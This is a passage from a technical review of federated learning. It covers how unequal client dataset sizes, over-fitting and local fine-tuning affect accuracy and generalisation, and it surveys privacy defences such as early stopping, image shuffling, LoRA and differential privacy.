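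Later benchmarks mostly agree, although some of their tests were mild. *A Thorough Assessment of the Non-IID Data Impact in Federated Learning* found that quantity skew had no effect on accuracy. It divided data among 30 clients and raised any client below a minimum size to that minimum. It tested label skew up to a Hellinger distance of 0.9 but quantity skew only up to 0.17, on a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap). Its result is therefore weak evidence about federations with extremely unequal clients.

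*The OARF Benchmark Suite* (2020) found that quantity skew lowered accuracy, though less than label skew did and with less sensitivity to α. Its clients trained with FedSGD, in which each client sends a gradient instead of training for several epochs, so prolonged local over-fitting is an unlikely cause. If every client calculated its gradient on all its data and the server weighted the gradients by dataset size, the result would be the same as in centralised training, however unequal the clients were. The loss of accuracy is probably related to how the experiment chose batches or weights.

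The review by Nguyen and colleagues rates the number of samples as having a "light" influence on convergence and label skew as having a "medium" one. It also warns that very small client datasets increase the differences between clients. As evidence, it compares published accuracies on the handwriting dataset EMNIST (median 88.8%) with those on FEMNIST, a version of it divided by writer (median 80.9%). The eight-point difference can't be attributed to client size, because the studies used different models, training methods and sometimes numbers of classes, and FEMNIST also has feature skew.

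In an experiment by Hussaini and colleagues, unequal client sizes raised accuracy by 2.3 points. One possible reason is that large clients take more steps per round. If the server weights clients by size, the weighted average number of steps is 1 + s² times what it would be with equal clients, where s is the standard deviation of client sizes divided by their mean. When s is 1, the average doubles, so after 100 rounds the shared model has effectively had more training. This would not explain the result if Hussaini and colleagues weighted clients equally, as their pseudocode indicates, but it might explain why McMahan and colleagues found unbalanced data slightly easier.

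### When unequal sizes do harm

The clearest danger is an aggregation method that gives small clients too much influence. In experiments by Li and colleagues, two algorithms designed for clients with different data lost much of their accuracy when clients differed only in dataset size. On Covtype, SCAFFOLD's accuracy fell from 88.0% with equal sizes to 63.2% with unequal ones, and FedNova's fell from 87.9% to 51.2%.

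Weighting clients by dataset size limits how much a small client's over-fitting affects the shared model, but SCAFFOLD weakens this protection. It corrects each client's training steps with an estimate of how that client's direction differs from the other clients'. The server combines these estimates with equal weights, so a noisy estimate from a tiny client counts as much as one from a large client.

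FedNova weights each client's change by its share of the examples, divides it by the number of steps the client took, then multiplies the total by an average number of steps. If all clients train for the same number of epochs, steps are proportional to dataset size, so the division cancels the weighting and every client's change has the same coefficient, Σp_k², where p_k is client k's share of the examples. Suppose one client has 9,000 of 10,000 examples and nine others share the rest equally. A small client's change would have a coefficient of 0.011 in ordinary federated averaging but 0.81 in FedNova. This works if a client's change grows in proportion to its steps. In practice, a large client's model moves less and less as it fits the data, so the small clients' changes count for too much. This may be why FedNova's accuracy fluctuated from round to round, though Li and colleagues did not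 test the explanation.

However, equal weighting does not always cause visible harm. If Hussaini and colleagues did weight clients equally, their shared model still performed well under quantity skew.

Over-fitting is harder to cancel when a few clients dominate. In the same example, the client with 9,000 examples supplies 90% of the shared model, so the other clients can do little to offset its over-fitting. This may not matter if all clients have similar data, because 9,000 examples are nearly the whole dataset. If their data differ, the model mostly learns the dominant client's kind of data. A federation with one dominant client is close to having only one client, and Yuan and colleagues found that accuracy on new clients rose steadily with the number of participating clients.

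Quantity skew might also make label skew worse, although in the experiment by Hussaini and colleagues, average accuracy did not fall when client sizes were made unequal as well as class mixes. Averages can hide harm to rare classes. If a disease appears only at the client with 20 examples, those cases have a weight of 0.2% in the shared model, and a model that never diagnoses the disease loses only 0.2 points of accuracy on pooled data. Yuan and colleagues recommend reporting the spread of accuracy across clients as well as the average. In their experiments, very low accuracy was more common among new clients than among participating ones.

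### When over-fitting is benign

Ju, Yang and colleagues (2024) prove in *Can We Theoretically Quantify the Impacts of Local Updates* that a shared model can be accurate even if every client fits its data perfectly, noise included. This is called benign over-fitting. They study m clients training a linear model with p parameters. In every round, each client gets n new examples, with p greater than n + 1, and trains until its error on them is zero. Many sets of parameters achieve this, and training finds the one closest to the model the client received.

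Let e_t be the expected squared distance between the shared model and the true parameters after t rounds, and σ² the variance of the noise in the outputs. If the same true parameters apply at every client,

$$e_t=C^t e_0+\frac{1-C^t}{1-C}\,D,$$

$$C=\frac{1}{m}\Bigl(1-\frac{n}{p}\Bigr)+\frac{m-1}{m}\Bigl(1-\frac{n}{p}\Bigr)^2,\qquad D=\frac{n\sigma^2}{m(p-n-1)}.$$

C is the fraction of the earlier error that remains after each round, and D is the error that fitting new noise adds. For ten clients with 20 examples each and σ² = 1, the formula gives:

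| Parameters | Error after very many rounds | Initial error left after 40 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 2.03 | almost none |
| 30 | 0.26 | almost none |
| 200 | 0.06 | 0.03% |
| 2,000 | 0.05 | 47% |

Over-fitting does the most damage when the model has barely enough parameters to fit the data, because fitting the noise then takes large changes to those parameters. With many more parameters, small changes are enough, and averaging over ten clients reduces their effect further. But larger models learn more slowly, so they need more training rounds. Simulations by Ju and colleagues agreed with the formula.

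The theory also suggests that a very small client may harm a large model less than the blood-pressure example implies. In that example, a small client's estimate is noisier than a large one's, but when the number of parameters p is far larger than the number of examples n, the noise that enters one client's model is nσ²/(p − n − 1), which grows with n. With 10,000 parameters, it is 0.002σ² for a client with 20 examples and 0.125σ² for one with 1,109. The small client has less noise to fit, though the model also learns less from it.

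Ju and colleagues also analysed shorter local training, in which clients use each example once. In a simulation with 144 examples per client, 200 parameters and five rounds, the best number of local steps was 15 with three clients, 19 with ten clients and 27 with 25 clients, so federations with more clients could benefit from longer local training. More steps always helped when there was no noise, the batch size was fixed and the learning rate was small enough.

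These results may not carry over to real small clients. The models are linear, the inputs follow a normal distribution, and every client gets new examples in each round. A clinic that trained on the same 20 records in every round would fit the same noise each time, so its errors would not average out across rounds as they do in the theory.

This kind of over-fitting is benign for accuracy but can still put privacy at risk, because each client's local model exactly reproduces the outputs of its latest training examples, including their noise, and the server receives that model before averaging it.

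## Performance on new tasks after local fine-tuning

A shared model can do well on new clients but fail on new tasks, which involve classes, instructions or kinds of data that no client trained on. The risk is greatest for federations that start from a large pretrained model, which can already do many things that the clients' data do not cover. For example, a model pretrained on public images may recognise hundreds of kinds of animal, while the clients have photographs of only ten. Fine-tuning on those ten can make it worse at recognising the rest.

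### How fine-tuning distorts general features

The lower layers of an image classifier, known as the feature extractor, turn an image into a list of numbers called features, and the output layer turns the features into a score for each class. To adapt a pretrained model to new classes, developers usually keep the feature extractor and add a new output layer with random weights. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) showed that training the feature extractor and output layer together from this starting point can damage the features.

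In a simple linear network, the features of an input x are Bx and the prediction is vᵀBx, where v is the output layer. If the right answer is y, the gradient of the squared error with respect to B is

$$\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial B}=2\,(v^{\top}Bx-y)\,v\,x^{\top}.$$

The change to B is proportional to the error, so a badly fitted output layer causes large changes. These changes act only along the training inputs, so an input at right angles to all of them keeps its old features. The output layer adjusts to the altered features and then no longer suits the unaltered ones.

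Suppose a model should give a score of 2 to any photograph of an animal. There are ten species, and one client has photographs of three. Each species affects a separate part of the input. The network turns a photograph of species c into a single feature b_c, and the output layer multiplies it by a weight v to give the score v·b_c. Pretraining has set all ten features to 1, so v = 2 would give the right score for every species, but v starts at 1.

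If the client trains only the output layer, v rises to 2 and the model scores all ten species correctly, including the seven missing from the client's data. If the client trains every layer, v rises together with b₁, b₂ and b₃, the features for the client's three species. With very small steps, v² − (b₁² + b₂² + b₃²) stays at its initial value of −2, and training ends when v·b = 2 for each of these species, which gives v = 1.61 and b = 1.24. The other seven features are still 1, so their species score 1.61 instead of 2.

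Stopping earlier would not help, because v climbs from 1 to 1.61 and never reaches 2. Training the output layer first helps because it brings v to 2, where the error is zero, so the features no longer change when the client then trains the whole network.

Kumar and colleagues tested real networks on data that differed from the training data. In one case, the bears in the training images were black bears and sloth bears, and those in the test images were brown bears and polar bears. These are the averages over six training datasets and ten shifted test sets:

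| Training method | Accuracy on data like the training data | Accuracy on shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Output layer only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Output layer first, then whole network | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Even with the shifted data used to choose when to stop, training the whole network reached only 61.3%. Ordinary over-fitting late in training therefore can't explain most of the drop in performance. Training the whole network did better than training only the output layer when the test data closely resembled the training data, or when the pretrained features were poor.

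The effect is less clear-cut in practice than in the linear example. On the animal dataset, fine-tuning moved the features of images similar to the training images only about 13% further than those of the shifted images. Training the output layer first made both movements nearly 20 times smaller.

These training sets had between 20,000 and more than a million images, so distortion can occur even when the dataset is not small. A small dataset could make it worse, because fewer examples leave more directions uncovered. Kumar and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which training only the output layer could outperform training the whole network, even on ordinary test data, when there were very few examples. With more than 30 examples per class, training the whole network did better on all 11 datasets.

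### Missing classes in the output layer

Even with good features, a model fine-tuned by a client with only three of ten classes will stop predicting the other seven after enough training. Suppose the classifier starts by giving each class a probability of 10% and trains on one image from each of the client's three classes. With the usual cross-entropy loss, each image pushes the score of its own class up by 0.9 units and every other score down by 0.1. In total, the client's three classes each gain 0.7 and the other seven each lose 0.3. None of the client's images ever push those seven scores back up. Once the model stops predicting those classes, its accuracy on an even mix of all ten can't exceed 30%.

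Training the output layer first does not prevent this, because that stage uses the same three classes.

### Personal fine-tuning on seven datasets

*A Closer Look at Personalized Fine-Tuning in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Chen, Ghoukasian and colleagues, 2025) tested both ways of fine-tuning in federations. The clients trained a shared model with federated averaging, then each fine-tuned it for 15 epochs. Local accuracy is the fine-tuned model's accuracy on the client's own test data, and global accuracy is its average accuracy on the other clients' test data.

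| Data, and how clients differ | Local, whole network | Local, output layer first | Global, whole network | Global, output layer first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit5: five sources of digits | 91.2% | 91.2% | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| DomainNet: six styles of picture | 64.9% | 68.5% | 42.5% | 57.5% |
| CIFAR10-C: 50 kinds of image corruption | 54.5% | 63.6% | 44.2% | 55.4% |
| CIFAR100-C: 50 kinds of image corruption | 20.1% | 32.6% | 14.5% | 25.4% |
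| CheXpert: link between sex and diagnosis | 76.2% | 77.6% | 76.3% | 77.5% |
| CelebA: link between sex and hair colour | 90.6% | 93.2% | 73.8% | 83.3% |
| CIFAR-10: label skew, α = 0.1 | 87.2% | 90.2% | 16.7% | 17.7% |

Global accuracy was about 10 to 15 points higher on five of the datasets when the output layer was trained first. On Digit5, one of the five, local accuracy did not change, so the greater loss of general ability from training the whole network from the start had not benefited the clients. On the two sets of corrupted images, training the output layer first also raised local accuracy, by 9 and 13 points, which suggests that training the whole network from the start had over-fitted enough to reduce accuracy even on each client's own unseen data.

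Local fine-tuning made almost no difference to global accuracy under label skew. Missing classes in the output layer would explain this, since most clients have few examples of most classes.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether the output-first method does better only because it fits the local data less closely. On Digit5, they held the training loss near fixed levels by reversing the training steps whenever it fell too low. At the same training loss, the output-first method still had higher global accuracy. This supports the view that distorted features cause the damage.

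The paper also tests LoRA on DomainNet with a vision transformer. Global accuracy was only about 27%, so training few parameters did not protect the model's general abilities. The paper compares this with 57.5% for training the output layer first, but its main results give the same figure for a ResNet, so the comparison may involve two different networks.

Global accuracy here measures how much a model forgets about other clients' data. Those clients helped train the shared model and have the same possible classes, so the test does not cover new tasks. The experiments also do not vary the size of clients' datasets.

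### Base-to-novel tests for image-text models

Ordinary classifiers have no output for a class outside their training data, but image-text models can recognise one from its name. CLIP, the usual example, has one network that turns an image into a vector z and another that turns a phrase such as "a photo of a cat" into a vector t. The probability of class c is

$$p(c\mid x)=\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z,t_c)/\tau)}{\sum_j\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z,t_j)/\tau)},$$

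where sim measures how closely two vectors align and τ controls how strongly the model favours the best match. Adding a class requires only a new phrase.

A base-to-novel test divides a dataset's classes into two halves. Clients train on the base classes, and researchers test the resulting model on both the base and novel classes. CLIP's accuracy before fine-tuning is the baseline for measuring any loss.

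Ma, Cheng and Xu (2026), in *Decoupled Training with Local Reinforcement Fine-Tuning in Federated Learning*, ran this test on nine datasets with five clients and 20 rounds. Clients had 4, 8 or 16 images per class, or all the available images. In the IID setting, every client had all the base classes in equal proportions, and in the most extreme non-IID setting, no two clients shared a class. Before fine-tuning, CLIP was about 82% accurate on the novel classes. After fine-tuning, six methods had these accuracies on them:

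| Method | IID, 4 per class | IID, 16 per class | IID, all images | No shared classes, 4 per class | No shared classes, 16 per class | No shared classes, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptFL | 81.4% | 80.5% | 77.4% | 81.6% | 79.8% | 48.5% |
| FedPGP | 81.7% | 79.0% | 78.1% | 76.6% | 78.9% | 49.0% |
| FedMaPLe | 82.8% | 81.7% | 78.8% | 81.6% | 77.6% | 69.4% |
| pFedMMA | 79.9% | 76.3% | 73.7% | 77.8% | 72.5% | 45.3% |
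| pFedDC | 76.6% | 76.7% | 79.8% | 61.5% | 54.6% | 40.2% |
| FedDTL | 84.1% | 82.5% | 79.7% | 82.9% | 83.0% | 77.7% |

Most methods were more accurate on novel classes when clients had less data. When clients shared no classes, all six methods did better with four images per class than with all the images, and five of the six did so in the IID setting. If small datasets were the main cause of lost generality, one would expect accuracy to be lower with fewer images.

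Label skew reduced PromptFL's accuracy on novel classes most when clients had plenty of data. With all the images, accuracy fell from 77.4% in the IID setting to 66.5% at α = 0.5, 58.0% at α = 0.1 and 48.5% when clients shared no classes. With 16 images per class, it stayed between 76% and 81% across these settings.

The amount of training probably explains much of this. Clients trained for a fixed number of epochs, so those with more images took more steps. On CIFAR-100 with no shared classes, a client has ten base classes. At two epochs per round and a batch size of 64, it takes two steps per round with four images per class and about 158 with all its images. With so few steps, the small client's model can hardly move away from CLIP. The result could be very different if the small client also took 158 steps per round on its 40 images, but Ma and colleagues did not test this.

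Small datasets still lowered accuracy on the base classes, which clients trained on. In the IID setting, FedMaPLe's accuracy on these classes was 86.7% with four images per class and 94.0% with all of them. When clients shared no classes, however, more data could lower accuracy even on the base classes. PromptFL's fell from 80.4% to 63.0%, below CLIP's 79.6% without fine-tuning.

FedDTL, Ma and colleagues' method, lost the least. Its clients train the image network with LoRA, while the server trains the text network on image vectors that the clients upload. After some ordinary training, the clients switch to reinforcement learning. They add noise to an image's vector to get several different predictions, then reward the correct ones and penalise large departures from earlier models.

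In a separate comparison on seven datasets, adding only this two-stage training to ordinary federated LoRA raised novel accuracy from 70.5% to 76.4% but lowered base accuracy from 58.1% to 47.9% when clients had all their data and shared no classes. The full method, with the text network trained on the server, reached 80.6% novel accuracy and 90.6% base accuracy.

### Unseen tasks for language models

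For a language model, a new task might be finding the overlap between two sentences when the training data contained only translation and summaries. In *Federated Fine-tuning of Large Language Models under Heterogeneous Tasks and Client Resources* (NeurIPS 2024), Bai, Chen and colleagues simulated more than 1,600 clients with one language task each. They fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model and tested it on clients that had not yet taken part.

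The FlexLoRA paper examines whether clients with powerful devices should train larger LoRA matrices. Its method allows ranks from 8 to 200. The server multiplies each client's two matrices together, averages the products, and sends each client the closest approximation to the average that its rank allows.

The scores on unseen clients use Rouge-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that an answer shares with a reference answer, on a scale up to 100. With ordinary federated averaging, the score was 56.5 when all clients used the same rank and between 57.4 and 58.1 with FlexLoRA, depending on the mix of ranks. With FedIT, a stronger baseline, FlexLoRA raised the score from 61.3 to at most 62.2, which is within the variation between runs. On 119 separate evaluation tasks, FlexLoRA improved results by 1.0% on average across three baselines.

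These gains are small, but they are evidence against the idea that large adapters make a shared model too narrow. Bai and colleagues also found a much lower test loss when every client used rank 200 instead of rank 8. The test on unseen clients is somewhat lenient, since the 1,600 tasks belong to only 76 types and a new client's task may resemble one from training.

### Adapters that are too large for a client's data

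Other researchers argue that large adapters over-fit. *FedLoDrop* (2025) describes over-fitting as a significant challenge in fine-tuning and notes that a lower LoRA rank may reduce it but limit what the model can learn. *FedTPA* (Chen, Zhang and Ding, 2026) argues that clients with simple tasks, or with data close to the federation's average, have more adapter parameters than they need. Its method gives these clients smaller adapters. It shrinks an adapter further if the client's training loss falls while its validation loss rises, and enlarges it if the training loss rises.

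The FedTPA experiments used five clients with an average of about 290 training examples each. On a general instruction dataset, FedTPA scored between 35.5 and 36.4 on Rouge-L, compared with 33.5 to 34.0 for FedIT at a fixed rank of 16. On Chinese legal tasks, FedTPA scored about 50.1, compared with 49.5 to 49.8 for FedIT.

Adapter size explains only part of this. FedTPA also gives more weight to clients whose adapters contribute more to reducing the loss. Replacing those weights with ordinary weighting by dataset size lowered the score on the legal tasks to about 49, below FedIT's. On the general dataset, adapting the sizes without those weights still improved the score by 0.5 to 1.3 points. The test data came from the same datasets as the training data, so the experiment does not measure performance on unseen tasks.

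A poor result at high rank may also come from a badly chosen scaling factor rather than over-fitting. LoRA multiplies its update by this factor before adding it to the frozen weights, and the best value depends on the rank. At rank 512 in *Stabilized Fine-Tuning with LoRA in Federated Learning* (2026), a standard method reached 81.3% accuracy and a version with a different scaling factor reached 87.7%, so the number of parameters was evidently not the main problem.

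Very small adapters can also reduce accuracy. In *FedMomentum* (2026), accuracy on mathematics problems kept rising as the rank increased from 16 to 64, and all methods did much worse at ranks 1 and 2. Mathematical reasoning may need more capacity than the simple tasks discussed in FedTPA. None of these studies shows that an adapter is too large for a client's data, because none varies the rank and the number of examples per client separately and then tests on unseen tasks.

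### The case for local adaptation

Many clients don't need the abilities that fine-tuning damages, and the shared model may work badly for them without fine-tuning. In *Salvaging Federated Learning by Local Adaptation*, Yu, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) trained a shared model to predict the next word in posts by 80,000 Reddit users. For 7,377 of them, it was less accurate on their later posts than a model trained only on their earlier ones.

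The researchers then adapted the shared model to 79,097 of the users. Afterwards, only 28 would have done better with a model trained only on their own data. Average accuracy rose by 2.3 percentage points, from about 20%. These figures appear to be based on the best of four adaptation techniques for each user, so any one technique would probably have produced a smaller gain. Training only the top layer worked best overall.

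Adaptation helped most for users for whom the shared model was least accurate. It also helped most for users with few words and small vocabularies, which is evidence against the view that adaptation mainly harms small clients. But every user had at least 150 posts, so the result may not extend to a client with 20 records. The tests also measured only how well the model predicted each user's own posts.

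Adaptation can help even when clients' tasks have little in common. *FedALT* (Bian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave each of eight clients a different language task. A single averaged LoRA adapter had a mean score of 62.2, compared with 62.8 for adapters that clients trained alone, and did worse than those adapters on four of the tasks. In FedALT, each client keeps its own adapter and combines it with a frozen average of the others' adapters, in proportions that depend on the input. This raised the mean score to 67.6, although the client that turned structured data into text still did best with an adapter trained alone.

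### Personal models and updates to the shared model

A phone keyboard that keeps its adapted model on the device mainly needs to predict its owner's messages well, so it matters little if the model gets worse at other people's. Specialising this narrowly is riskier for a hospital, because its future patients may resemble those of other hospitals more than its own past patients. The hospital could also keep the original shared model for unfamiliar cases.

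A client can receive a shared model without contributing to it. When Yu and colleagues retrained their model without the 7,377 users it had served badly, its average accuracy over all users hardly changed (20.01% against 20.02%). Even for the excluded users, average accuracy fell only from 20.3% to 20.1%. Such users could adapt the shared model privately and send no updates.

When clients send their adapted models back for averaging, the length of local training affects the shared model. In another experiment, Yu and colleagues took a shared CIFAR-10 model that was 90.4% accurate, fine-tuned it separately for each client and averaged the results. The new shared model was 91.2% accurate after five epochs of fine-tuning and 92.6% accurate after 50, but only 89.2% accurate after 100, which was worse than the original.

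That test covered only the ten classes in the training data, and averaging may preserve other abilities less well. In PromptFL, the server averages the small prompts that clients train, but the method still lost much of its accuracy on novel classes when clients had all their data and no classes in common.

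## Measures against over-fitting and what they do for privacy and accuracy

If over-fitting causes both leakage and poor generalisation, a measure that reduces it should help with both. A few measures improve both privacy and generalisation under some conditions. Most of the others protect records but reduce accuracy somewhat. Secure aggregation hides clients' updates but doesn't affect over-fitting.

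### Fewer epochs and early stopping

The simplest measure is to train for fewer epochs in each round. Hu and colleagues found that this made source inference on CIFAR-10 much less successful when clients had similar class mixes. The effect on accuracy depends on label skew. Xu and colleagues gave each client five images and found that shorter local training raised accuracy when a client's images all came from one class, but lowered it when their classes were random.

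Running more rounds to make up for shorter local training cancels part of the benefit. One epoch in each of 100 rounds uses every record as often as ten epochs in each of ten rounds, but it gives the server ten times as many updates to examine. For a client with several batches, shorter local training can also make gradient inversion easier.

Early stopping ends training when accuracy on held-out data stops improving. Bossy and colleagues report that Llama 3.2 3B, fine-tuned with LoRA across three clients, answered 56.4% of medical test questions correctly after two rounds and again after five. Memorisation rose in every round, so the last three rounds added leakage but no accuracy. Choosing when to stop is harder for other models. With all its parameters trained, Llama 2 7B went from 48.8% after two rounds to 48.2% after three and 51.1% after five. Stopping at the first fall would have left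 accuracy about three points lower than after five rounds.

A client with 20 examples can hardly tell when to stop training. Suppose it holds out four of them, and one more epoch makes the model wrong on 10% of the cases it used to get right. There is a 66% chance (0.9⁴) that none of the four is among those cases, so the client would probably see no change, despite giving up a fifth of its training data for the test. If 100 such clients each held out two records and reported only how many the model got right, the federation would have 200 test records and could easily detect the same fall. But all the clients would then have to stop at the same point, although some may over-fit sooner than others.

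In *United We Defend*, Bai and colleagues object that early stopping also treats all records alike. Their defence, CoFedMID, limits how often clients use each record. Clients that trust one another form a group and divide up the classes, so that each trains on only some of its classes in a round. They also use fewer records as training continues. Each client then adds back the excluded records that contribute most to accuracy. The clients also add noise to their updates, which cancels out within the group. On three datasets, CoFedMID significantly weakened seven attacks that follow the model over many rounds, with a small loss of accuracy. It may suit small clients less well, because a client with 20 images that trains on half its classes has only about ten images for the round.

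### Regularisation

Weight decay is a form of regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely. Under the stability bound of Hardt and colleagues, a client with 20 examples would need a weight-decay penalty about 100 times stronger than a client with 2,000 to get the same protection. A penalty that strong could prevent the smaller client's model from learning much.

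Other forms change the training data. Augmentation trains the model on altered copies, such as flipped or cropped images, so it rarely receives exactly the same input twice. However, augmenting scans from 20 patients doesn't add data from any new patients.

Adding noise does not necessarily stop a model from memorising its training data. Bossy and colleagues tried NEFTune, which adds random noise to the numbers that represent each word during fine-tuning. Without the noise, a model trained centrally with LoRA closely reproduced 42% of the test passages from medical records that appeared ten times in the training data. With low to moderate noise, the share was 44–45%. It fell to 10% only with so much noise that accuracy dropped from 56% to 39%.

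Bai and colleagues report that regularisation, Mixup (training on blends of two examples) and distillation (training one model to imitate another) have failed against attacks that use information from many training rounds. FinP lowered the average source-inference risk in some tests but did not reliably make the risk more equal across clients.

### Shuffled images in CSVAR

*CSVAR*, by Chen and colleagues, scrambles each training image in a new way for every epoch. The method has four steps:

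1. The client divides the image into square regions. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 196 regions, each 16 pixels wide.
2. It calculates how much the pixel values vary within each region. Faces and other detailed areas vary a lot, and plain backgrounds vary little.
3. It cuts regions with above-median variance into 16 blocks of 4 by 4 pixels, and the others into four blocks of 8 by 8.
4. It shuffles the blocks within each region, separately for red, green and blue.

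Four blocks can be arranged in 24 orders, which gives 13,824 combinations across three colours. Sixteen blocks have about 21 trillion orders for each colour. The network therefore almost never trains on the same version of an image twice, but it can still use the overall layout and the detail within blocks.

As models over-fitted, the AUC of Chen and colleagues' membership attack rose from near 0.5 to 0.70. They then compared CSVAR with ordinary training and with adding random noise to the images. The accuracies below are averages over three networks:

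| Training images | Attack AUC | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.70 | 97.1% | 84.8% | 87.3% |
| With random noise | 0.66 | 96.5% | 81.0% | 73.8% |
| Shuffled by CSVAR | 0.60 | 96.7% | 84.2% | 83.6% |

CSVAR halved the attack's advantage over guessing but lowered accuracy on all three datasets. The drop was less than one point on digits and CIFAR-10. It was largest on the faces, a set of only 400 greyscale photographs of 40 people and the closest in size to a small client's dataset. Shuffling colours separately has no added effect on greyscale images.

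A reconstruction attack that trains an image generator against the shared model recovered recognisable faces and digits after ordinary training. With added noise, their main features were still visible. With CSVAR, the attack produced only noise.

These results are limited because Chen and colleagues do not give the number of clients or how much data each held, and they report AUC instead of the share of members identified at a low false positive rate. They also did not test an attacker who knows about the shuffling. Such an attacker could shuffle a candidate image in many ways and average the model's loss over the versions, much as the stronger version of LiRA queries several altered copies. They call the noise baseline differential privacy but give no epsilon for it, so the comparison is weak evidence about differentially private training.

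### Training fewer parameters with LoRA

In their federated experiment, Bossy and colleagues compared LoRA at rank 16 with training all parameters. One client had about 190,000 medical exam questions, another about 50,000 questions on research abstracts, and the third 10,000 flashcards. The researchers added medical records describing 296 patients to these datasets, and 30% of the records appeared ten times.

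The reduction in memorisation, up to tenfold, was large for Llama 2 7B and smaller for Mistral 7B. After five rounds, the models had these accuracies on medical questions:

| Model | All parameters | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 44.5% | 43.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 57.8% | 56.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.1% | 49.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 60.2% | 60.8% |

LoRA lowered accuracy by one to two points for three of the models and raised it slightly for the fourth. When Bossy and colleagues tracked Llama 3.2 3B through centralised training, LoRA memorised less than full fine-tuning at similar levels of accuracy, which suggests that it doesn't memorise less only because it learns less.

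Memorisation rose sharply with the rank. In centralised training, the same model reproduced none of the passages repeated ten times at rank 4, 0.3% at rank 16, 21% at rank 64 and 37% at rank 128. Accuracy stayed at about 51% across these ranks, so the extra parameters brought no benefit. At rank 256, accuracy rose to 54%, and the model reproduced 49% of the passages.

The benefit of LoRA also varies between datasets. With a 70-billion-parameter model, it cut the share of closely reproduced passages from 55% to 17% on legal texts, but only from 55% to 50% on financial ones. Bossy and colleagues suspect that the training settings for the financial texts were badly chosen.

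Two additions to LoRA reduced memorisation further. The first, gradient clipping, shortens any gradient longer than a set threshold. Lowering the threshold from 1 to 0.0001 cut the share of closely reproduced passages from 42% to 9%, while accuracy rose from 52.0% to 53.6%. This is one of the few cases where a measure improved both privacy and accuracy, although lowering the threshold to 0.00001 reduced accuracy to 49.1%. The second, Goldfish loss, leaves some words out of the training loss so that the model can't learn a passage word for word. Leaving out one word in four cut the share of closely reproduced passages from 29% to 5% and accuracy from 55.0% to 53.4%.

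All the federated clients had at least 10,000 examples, so the experiment does not show how much LoRA helps a client with only 20 examples. A server that alters the model can still invert updates when clients use LoRA. The evidence on new tasks is mixed. Bossy and colleagues cite earlier work in which LoRA preserved more of a model's original knowledge than full fine-tuning, but LoRA did not protect accuracy on other clients' data in the personal fine-tuning experiments on DomainNet.

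### Differentially private training for records

None of the measures so far guarantees anything about an attack that nobody has tried. Differential privacy does. Hasırcıoğlu and Gündüz (2022), in *Privacy Amplification via Random Participation in Federated Learning*, give the standard definition. A training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible results,

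$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta.$$

With ε = 1, adding a record can multiply the probability of any result by at most about 2.7, apart from a small allowance δ. To achieve this, a client changes each step of gradient descent:

1. It puts each of its n_k records in the batch with probability B/n_k, so the batch has B records on average.
2. It calculates a separate gradient for each record in the batch.
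3. It shortens any gradient longer than C to length C, which limits the influence of one record.
4. It adds up the gradients, adds random noise with standard deviation σC to every parameter's total, and divides by B.
5. It updates the model with the result.

Each step adds to the privacy loss, and the client chooses the noise multiplier σ so that the total loss over all steps stays within ε.

Random batches help, because a record that isn't in the batch can't leak in that step. If a step would have ε = 1 with the record certain to be in the batch, sampling at rate q = B/n_k reduces this to

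$$\varepsilon_q=\log\bigl(1+q\,(e-1)\bigr).$$

A small client gets less of this benefit. With a batch size of B = 50, a client with 100 records uses half of them in every step, while a client with 10,000 uses one in 200. *Noise-Aware Algorithm for Heterogeneous Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2024) uses the same ratio of batch size to dataset size in its analysis of the noise in each client's gradients.

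For T steps, a standard approximation gives the total privacy loss as

$$\mu\approx\frac{B}{n_k}\sqrt{T\,(e^{1/\sigma^2}-1)}.$$

Here μ is the number of standard deviations that separate the results of training with and without the record. A guarantee of ε = 1 with δ = 0.00001 requires μ to be about 0.27. For 50 epochs in total, this gives:

| | 100 records | 10,000 records |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling rate | 50% | 0.5% |
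| ε for one step, if 1 without sampling | 0.62 | 0.0086 |
| Steps in 50 epochs | 100 | 10,000 |
| Noise multiplier for a total ε of 1 | about 19 | about 2 |

The small client needs more than nine times as much noise in each step and takes only a hundredth as many steps. Useful changes add up in proportion to the number of steps, T, but random noise grows only with √T, so taking fewer steps leaves more noise relative to what the model learns. Together, these two effects give the small client nearly 100 times as much relative noise, about the same as the ratio between the sizes of the two datasets.

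Smaller batches would do little to reduce the effect of noise on the small client's training. *Federated f-Differential Privacy* (2021) notes that they give more privacy for the same number of examples processed, but that batch size strongly affects how fast training converges. With a batch size of B = 5, the small client's noise multiplier would fall from about 19 to 6, but each noisy sum would contain only a tenth as many gradients. Over 50 epochs, the ratio of noise to useful change in the model would be almost the same as with the larger batch size.

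Training fewer parameters helps because the client adds noise to each one. The length of the noise vector grows with the square root of the number of parameters, so an adapter with 65,500 parameters gets a sixteenth as much noise as the full matrix, which has 16.8 million.

Small clients also do better if a trusted server adds the noise. If 100 clients with equal amounts of data each add enough noise to protect their own records, the total noise is ten times larger than if the server added one client's amount to the sum. Hasırcıoğlu and Gündüz also let clients decide at random whether to take part in a round, and keep this secret from everyone but the server. For small local datasets, the privacy guarantee is close to that of centralised training. With large datasets, the change in the model can reveal that a client took part. This weakens the protection, but it is still better than if clients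 only sampled from their own records.

### Protecting whole clients

One person may have produced all the records on a phone, so hiding a single message may not be enough. Client-level differential privacy uses the same definition, but D and D′ differ by one client's entire dataset. *Federated LoRA with Sparse Communication* (Kuo, Raje and colleagues, 2024) describes a procedure in which clients train normally and send their updates to the server. The server shortens any update that exceeds a maximum length, combines the updates, and adds noise scaled to that maximum.

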